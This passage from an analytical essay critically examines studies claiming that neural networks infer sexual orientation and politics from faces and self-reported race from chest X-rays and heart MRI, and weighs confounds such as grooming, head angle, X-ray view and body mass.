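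Leuner also claims that his classifiers are stable under changes of makeup, glasses, facial hair and pose. The evidence is six photographs, a pair from each of the three critics, who had changed their appearance to fit a gay or a straight stereotype. All three classifiers gave both pictures in each pair the same label. Leuner puts the probability of this at 1 in 512, but that assumes each label is equally likely to be gay or straight. A classifier that called 80% of all pictures straight, whatever they showed, would give matching labels on all three pairs 31% of the time. A label can also stay the same while the score behind it drops from 0.95 to 0.60, so the changes may have affected the scores without moving them across the cut-off.

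Leuner found weak correlations between head pose and sexual orientation, although his summary states that the two are not correlated. He had already discarded pictures in which the head was turned or tipped far from the camera. In the rest, sexual orientation correlated with sideways tilt of the head at 0.16 for men and with vertical angle at 0.10 for women. Still, if the angles follow bell curves, sideways tilt alone would give an AUC of about 0.59 for men. Leuner leaves open how much of the prediction comes from facial structure and how much from presentation.

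Kosinski and Wang list two successful replications, Leuner's and a 2022 study by Dawei Wang titled *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*. The title supports both their warning about privacy and the critics' explanation. Replicating a score does not by itself confirm the reason for it, and a finding about presentation does not rule out a contribution from facial structure.

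### Politics, without the makeup and the beards

Kosinski made a similar claim about politics. He applied a face-recognition network to 1,085,795 faces from social media, according to PsyPost's *Facial recognition technology can predict a person's political orientation with 72% accuracy* (2021). The 72% is again an AUC. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), he described political orientation as one of the traits "not obvious to humans". But people chose these pictures themselves, and the pictures could contain the same range of cues as the dating photographs.

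His next study used portraits taken under controlled conditions. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023; published in *American Psychologist* in 2024) analysed portraits of 591 people recruited at a private university, with an average age of 22. The participants covered their clothes with a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and wiped their faces until a fresh wipe showed no makeup. They pulled back their hair, sat upright at a fixed distance from one camera and relaxed their faces. The researchers then cropped each picture to the face and ears. They count makeup, facial hair, head orientation and image sharpness as confounds in earlier work, and cite both the 2018 study and Dawei Wang's.

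Each participant also answered five questions about politics. The researchers adjusted the answers for age, gender and ethnicity, then correlated the adjusted scores with the network's predictions. The correlation r, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.30), so the predictions account for about 5% of the variation in adjusted scores. Kosinski and colleagues convert the 2021 AUC of 0.72 into an r of 0.38. By the same conversion, an r of 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.63.

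The second study had far fewer people to learn from, and most of them were liberal, so the drop from 0.38 to 0.22 doesn't isolate the effect of self-presentation. Photographing each participant twice, once on arrival and once after the preparation, would have separated that effect from the differences between the samples.

According to the abstract, people did about as well as the network, with an r of 0.21. That is the highest of 15 results, which the researchers got by averaging from one to 15 ratings of each face. It comes from averaging 11 ratings, which only 145 faces had. With one rating per face, r was 0.02. Averaging reduces the noise in the ratings, but if the errors are independent, it can multiply r by at most the square root of the number of ratings, here raising it from 0.02 to about 0.07. Either the true correlation for single ratings is somewhat higher than 0.02, which the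 confidence interval allows, or 0.21 is partly luck. The study is therefore weak evidence that people can see the signal, and it does not show that they can't.

The evidence against visible grooming as the explanation is much stronger. Clothing, jewellery, makeup, beards and hairstyle cannot explain the network's result unless the preparation failed. Differences between cameras cannot explain it either. The researchers covered small squares of the portraits in turn, and covering hair or background had almost no effect on the predictions. But covering the eyebrows did affect them, and nobody can undo plucking or shaping in a single session.

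Ethnicity is another possible confounder, since the researchers recorded it only as "Caucasian" or not. The correlation was also 0.22 among the 436 people recorded as Caucasian, so differences between the two categories do not explain it. Differences in ancestry among those 436 people could still vary with politics.

Head angle is harder to rule out as an explanation. The only measurable feature clearly linked to politics was the size of the lower face, which tended to be smaller in liberals, with a correlation of 0.14. In the average faces, liberals' noses and lips also sat slightly lower. Tipping the head slightly forward would produce the same pattern, for the reason critics gave about selfies. Kosinski and colleagues told participants to hold the chin level, checked that both ears looked the same size, and averaged each portrait's features with those of its mirror image. The last two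 steps address turning left or right, but not tilting up or down. The researchers saw no difference in head orientation in the average faces, but acknowledge that three-dimensional scans would give better control.

The researchers then applied the classifier to official portraits of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada, and the correlation with party was 0.13. The classifier was trained on portraits without makeup or beards, so it could not have learned to use them, and the result supports a link between politics and the face itself. The correlation is small, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.57. The researchers note that voters may prefer candidates whose looks match their politics, in which case politicians' faces would differ even if other people's did not. A beard, a smile or a raised chin in the politicians' portraits could also make the lower face look larger,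 which the classifier had learned to associate with conservatives.

Even if the signal comes from the face, it need not be inborn. Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways faces and politics could become linked. First, people may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person becomes dominant. Second, genes, hormones or social class may affect both faces and politics. Third, habits such as smiling, drinking and sunbathing may leave marks on the skin. The first and third depend partly on how people live and treat one another, and wiping the face or wearing a headband for the photograph doesn't remove their effects.

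## How do models tell a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray?

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but neural networks can do it very well. This makes race prediction the best-known candidate for an imperceptible signal. A chest X-ray shows little of a patient's clothing, makeup or hairstyle, so the social cues in the dispute over portraits don't obviously explain these predictions. Even if radiologists can't see the signal, it could come from how hospitals take X-rays rather than from the patient's body.

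The main evidence comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to classify patients as Asian, Black or White from chest X-rays, using the race that patients had reported themselves. The X-rays came from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Together these contain about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The researchers excluded Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them differently.

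When tested on new X-rays from the collection they were trained on, the networks had AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the collection and the racial group. On X-rays from a different collection, their AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks trained on other kinds of image had AUCs of 0.81 for mammograms and about 0.9 for X-rays of hands and necks.

The tests on other collections matter because a network that relied on one hospital's quirks, such as the style of its labels, would fail elsewhere. But all three collections come from American hospitals, which may share habits, such as using portable machines for the sickest patients. The tests are therefore weaker evidence against reliance on shared habits than against reliance on local quirks.

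### Body mass, disease and age

Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from information in the patients' records, without the images:

| Information given to the model | Collection | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.54 to 0.61 |
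| Disease labels | CheXpert | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Emory chest X-rays | 0.65 |

The abstract gives 0.61 for breast density, but that figure includes age.

The researchers also checked whether networks could still predict race among similar patients. Within groups of similar body mass, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays had no recorded finding, the AUC for Black patients was about 0.94, much the same as for all patients. Age and sex made no appreciable difference. Earlier research had found denser bones in Black patients on average, so the researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% to hide differences in bone density. New networks trained on these images still reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.945 for Black patients.

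Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks do not rely on proxies for race, although they accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. The evidence better supports this second, weaker claim. Body mass index is calculated only from height and weight, so two groups with the same index could still differ in the shape of the chest or the fat around it, both of which an X-ray shows.

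A network can also reach high accuracy by combining weak cues. Suppose it finds several independent cues, each with an AUC of 0.65, and the scores for each cue follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups. Combining about 24 of them would give an AUC of 0.97. If each cue had an AUC of 0.60, it would take about 55. A network could therefore reach the reported accuracy by using dozens of ordinary features, none of which would look important on its own.

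One result fits poorly with the claim that disease hardly matters. When the researchers trained a network on MIMIC-CXR data with equal disease distributions, its AUC for Black patients was only 0.75, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 after ordinary training. By the formula used earlier for the skin images, disease would explain 43% to 47% of the performance. However, equalising the diseases may have meant discarding many X-rays, and networks usually do worse when trained on fewer images. Training another network on an equally small random sample would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer images. Gichoya and colleagues list the 0.75 in a table but do not discuss it in the main text.

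The high AUC among patients with no finding suggests that the diseases on the list are not the main explanation. But software extracted the labels from radiologists' chest X-ray reports, which don't mention everything about a patient's health that affects the image.

### Where in the image is the information?

The researchers then altered the images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes which tests used newly trained networks and which used existing ones. The researchers trained new networks for the filter tests, so those results show only what information is available in the images.

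With a low-pass filter, the AUC stayed high until the images were very blurred, then fell sharply at a filter diameter of about 10, which keeps only waves that repeat up to five times across the image. With a high-pass filter, the AUC was still high at a diameter of 100, which removes waves that repeat fewer than 50 times. The researchers and their radiologists could not tell that these high-pass filtered images were X-rays.

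This is the most striking evidence for a signal that people can't see, but the researchers do not report a test in which radiologists could raise the contrast or practise with labelled examples. The fine detail in an X-ray includes rib edges and bone texture as well as faint noise from the machine.

The coarse structure of an X-ray also contains information about race. Networks trained on images of at least 160 by 160 pixels had an AUC above 0.95, and even those trained on 4 by 4 images did better than chance. A 4 by 4 image is too coarse to show fine noise or bone texture, but it can still show the rough proportions of the chest and how the brightness varies across it.

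Pixel brightness alone may carry information about race. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether networks can predict self-reported race from counts of how many pixels have each shade of grey, without any information about where the pixels are. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that the prediction works. These counts depend on the patient's fat and bone, but also on the exposure and how the software processes the image, so the result doesn't favour either the body or the imaging process as the source of the signal.

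To locate the information, the researchers divided each image into nine equal parts and trained a new network on each part, enlarged to full size. These are the AUCs for telling White patients from others in Banerjee and colleagues:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Training on any eight of the nine parts gave 0.90 or 0.91, so no single part is necessary, and a marker that hospital staff place in a corner can't explain the result. But the upper chest is far more useful than the area below it.

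Other tests ran existing networks on altered images. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 with strong random noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blur. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the noise was typically about a third of the full brightness range, so the surviving signal must be strong or spread over many pixels. The larger fall after blurring suggests that the networks relied on fine detail, though the blurred images may simply have differed too much from the training images. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted left an AUC of at least 0.67 in the published paper but at least 0.86 in the earlier version, so it is hard to say how important those regions were.

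Race prediction also became less accurate on CheXphoto, a set of photographed X-rays, but remained better than guessing. At least part of the signal therefore survives without the original pixel values. The drop in accuracy could come from glare or from the loss of a faint trace left by image acquisition.

### How hospitals take X-rays

Hospitals take frontal chest X-rays in two ways. In the standard view, the beam passes from the patient's back to the front. Portable machines usually send it from front to back, often while the patient is in bed. If one racial group gets portable X-rays more often, a network can use the difference between the two views to predict race.

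Gichoya and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models relied on differences in how patients were X-rayed, because all the patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went to the same places and underwent the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That presumption is doubtful, because staff did not X-ray everyone in the same way. Kim and colleagues report that portable machines produced 60.5% of the frontal X-rays in their MIMIC-CXR data. Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on images from a single type of equipment and a single hospital, and these networks still predicted race. This is better evidence that differences between machines don't explain the predictions, but staff can still choose different settings or position patients differently on the same machine.

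In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found in two popular X-ray collections that the technical settings for taking and processing the images influence networks trained to predict race. Lotter attributes this partly to biases in the original clinical data. Sutariya and Petersen describe the choice of view as a major contributor.

Lotter aimed to reduce underdiagnosis. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines this as falsely reporting that a patient is healthy, and found more of it among Black patients. Lotter reduced the bias by correcting for the technical differences, without using information about race. Such a correction could, for example, set separate cut-offs for portable and standard X-rays. The reduction in bias is good evidence that acquisition contributes to unequal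 diagnosis, but it doesn't measure how much of an AUC of 0.97 for race comes from acquisition.

The view is also related to the patient's health. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) compared the two views in 112,104 X-rays. The odds of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, being recorded were more than three times as high for front-to-back images as for back-to-front ones. The difference probably comes from both the imaging technique and the patients. A network that detects a portable X-ray is therefore picking up information about the patient's care, and often about how ill the patient is.

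Such a signal may be perceptible, because people who know what to look for can tell the two views apart. Radiologists could fail to predict race just because they don't know how the view varies with race in a particular hospital.

In the conference abstract *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CheXpert to tell White patients from others, then tested it on MIMIC-CXR. They kept the numbers of White and non-White patients equal but varied how strongly race was confounded with sex. The AUC fell from about 0.93 at 0% skew to about 0.87 at 100%, where all the White patients were women and all the others were men. When they did the same with age, divided at 40, the AUC fell to about 0.85.

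Bachina and colleagues conclude that race prediction may work mainly by detecting other confounding features. Their results don't support this for sex or age. A network that relied only on sex would have an AUC of either 0 or 1 on the most skewed test set, depending on which sex it associated with White patients. The network's AUC was 0.87, so most of its ability came from something else, though features linked to sex affected it somewhat. They also report a fall in AUC of 0.07 or 0.08 for every 10% of skew, which can't be right because ten such steps would add up to far more than the total fall.

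### Bones, lungs and collarbones

StylEx, the image generator that revealed the eyeliner cue, offers direct evidence about what one race classifier responded to. Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify Black patients from chest X-rays and reported three changes that affected its output:

| Change in the X-ray | Predicted chance that the patient is Black | The panel's suggested explanation |
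|---|---|---|
| Bones stand out more | Rises | Denser bones, perhaps because of living conditions that the data do not record |
| Larger upper lungs | Falls | Chronic lung disease, which may be less common in Black patients or less often looked for |
| Collarbones higher relative to the tops of the lungs | Falls | Different proportions of portable and standard X-rays |

The collarbone result was the opposite of what the panel expected. Patients usually lie back for portable X-rays, and their collarbones appear higher. Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates in the United States, so the panel expected them to have more portable X-rays and higher collarbones. But in the training data, White patients made up a larger share of the portable X-rays than of the standard ones, which could explain the reversal.

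The panel also considered that low bone density can curve the upper spine, which makes the collarbones appear lower. But low bone density is less strongly associated with Black patients, so by this explanation too, their collarbones should appear higher, which is the opposite of the result. The explanation based on the mix of X-rays is more plausible, but the panel proposed it after seeing the result, and it still needs to be tested. If it is correct, the same cue would mislead the classifier in a hospital with the opposite mix.

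The bone result is compatible with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that a newly trained network can predict race from images with capped brightness. Lang and colleagues showed that an existing classifier responds when bones stand out more, which can be true even if a new network can learn to do without the brightest pixels. The capped images also contain the outlines of the bones, and Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone tissue may have remained visible.

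The changes to the lungs and collarbones fit well with the results of the nine-part image test, because both involve the upper chest, which was the most informative area for the other networks. We can't conclude that those networks used the same features, but that would be worth checking.

All three changes are visible, at least when the generator exaggerates them, and a radiologist on the panel could help describe them. So some of what this classifier uses is not strictly imperceptible. We don't know how much, because the cues named in the chest X-ray extension of the skin study left most of a similar classifier's performance unexplained.

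The evidence that people can't do the task is also limited. Gichoya and colleagues cite a common belief among radiologists but do not report a test of their ability. The radiologists in the later comparison had no practice at judging race. A better test would first train them using StylEx's pairs, which exaggerate the differences, as in the experiment suggested for photographs of the retina.

### Looking outside the heart

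*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) used much more uniform images. These were heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White participants in UK Biobank, a British health research project. All came from one scanner, and the researchers matched each Black participant with a White participant of the same sex and nearly the same age. They trained networks to predict race from different versions of the images. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

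| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.959 |
| The image with the heart blurred | 0.913 |
| Hand-drawn maps of the heart's chambers and muscle | 0.742 |
| The image cropped around the heart | 0.554 |

Most of the available information was therefore outside the heart. Saliency maps highlighted image artefacts most strongly in 50% of the test images, other parts of the body in 42%, and the heart in only 6%. Some of the artefacts are faint copies of the skin and the fat beneath it, so they can carry information about the body even though the scanner produces them.

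The maps of the heart gave a higher accuracy than the cropped images, even though the crops also show the heart. This may be because the maps preserve the heart's position in the frame, which may depend on the rest of the body, while cropping removes it. Or the network may have failed to learn the heart's shape from a fairly small number of grey images. The cropped images' score of 0.554 is therefore weak evidence that the heart itself contains almost no information about race.

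The Black participants had a higher average body mass index, 28.6 compared with 26.9. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 0.554 when they matched participants for body mass as well as age. If this is right, differences in body fat could explain nearly all of the prediction, but the figure needs confirmation because it is identical to the one for cropped images. Even if it is correct, the explanation would not carry over directly to X-rays, because Gichoya and colleagues still got AUCs above 0.9 within groups of similar body mass.

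A single scanner can also change over time, and by chance the White participants were scanned in earlier years on average. Lee and colleagues found that matching participants by scan year made no difference to networks that outline the heart, but they do not report the same check for the networks that predicted race.

### Do diagnostic networks rely on race?

Many researchers worry more about diagnostic programs that encode race unintentionally than about programs designed to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues predicted race, with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, from the features of a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays.

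As with sex, information about race is available to a model, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. For example, Lee and colleagues predicted race with about 95% accuracy from the features of networks trained to outline the heart, even when all the training images came from one racial group. Those networks could not have learned a difference between the groups, so their features must have preserved a difference already in the images.

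Kim and colleagues found something similar in chest X-rays. Using six networks, four of them trained on everyday images rather than medical ones, they could tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. Removing the information a linear formula could use to predict race lowered the average AUC for medical findings by only 0.0015. The AUC for those findings still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average. These gaps followed differences in how common each finding was in each group, so unequal performance alone is not evidence that a network uses race.

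Sutariya and Petersen tested whether cropping X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs, or masking most of the area outside the lungs, would make race harder to predict from a diagnostic network's features. They trained the networks on MIMIC-CXR and also tested them on CheXpert.

| Preparation | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Disease AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
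| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping made race slightly harder to predict at the other hospital and hardly affected diagnosis there. But it did not make race harder to predict on MIMIC-CXR, and these AUCs measure how well race can be predicted, not whether a model relies on it for diagnosis. So it is too early to conclude, as Sutariya and Petersen do, that cropping effectively reduces racial shortcuts.

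They also evened out the contrast in small areas of each image, which left the race AUC on CheXpert at 0.624. If the signal came mainly from simple differences in local contrast, the AUC should probably have fallen, though they tested only one setting.

Their AUCs are far below 0.97 because they adapted a diagnostic network instead of training the whole network to predict race. They also used only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) had reported that similar random alterations make race harder to detect.

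### Race as a social category

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category that depends on how others see a person and how that person identifies. They used self-reported race because people discriminate on the basis of this identity, and because doctors rarely know a patient's genetic ancestry. They also note that genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. The networks therefore learned to predict patients' answers about their identity, not a biological measurement.

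A social category can still be linked to differences in the body. Housing, diet, work and access to medical care can all affect people's health, and some of the effects may be visible in an X-ray. Lang and colleagues' panel raised the possibility that bone density differs because of environmental exposures that the data do not record. Ancestry could contribute too, since some genetic variants can be more common in one socially defined group than in another. A network could combine traces of ancestry, living conditions and hospital care without distinguishing between them.

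A confirmed difference in bone density would show that a bodily feature varies with a social label among the patients in the data, not that race is a biological division. To find out why it varies, researchers could begin by comparing patients with similar ancestry but different living conditions, and patients with similar living conditions but different ancestry, imaging everyone with the same machine, view and settings.
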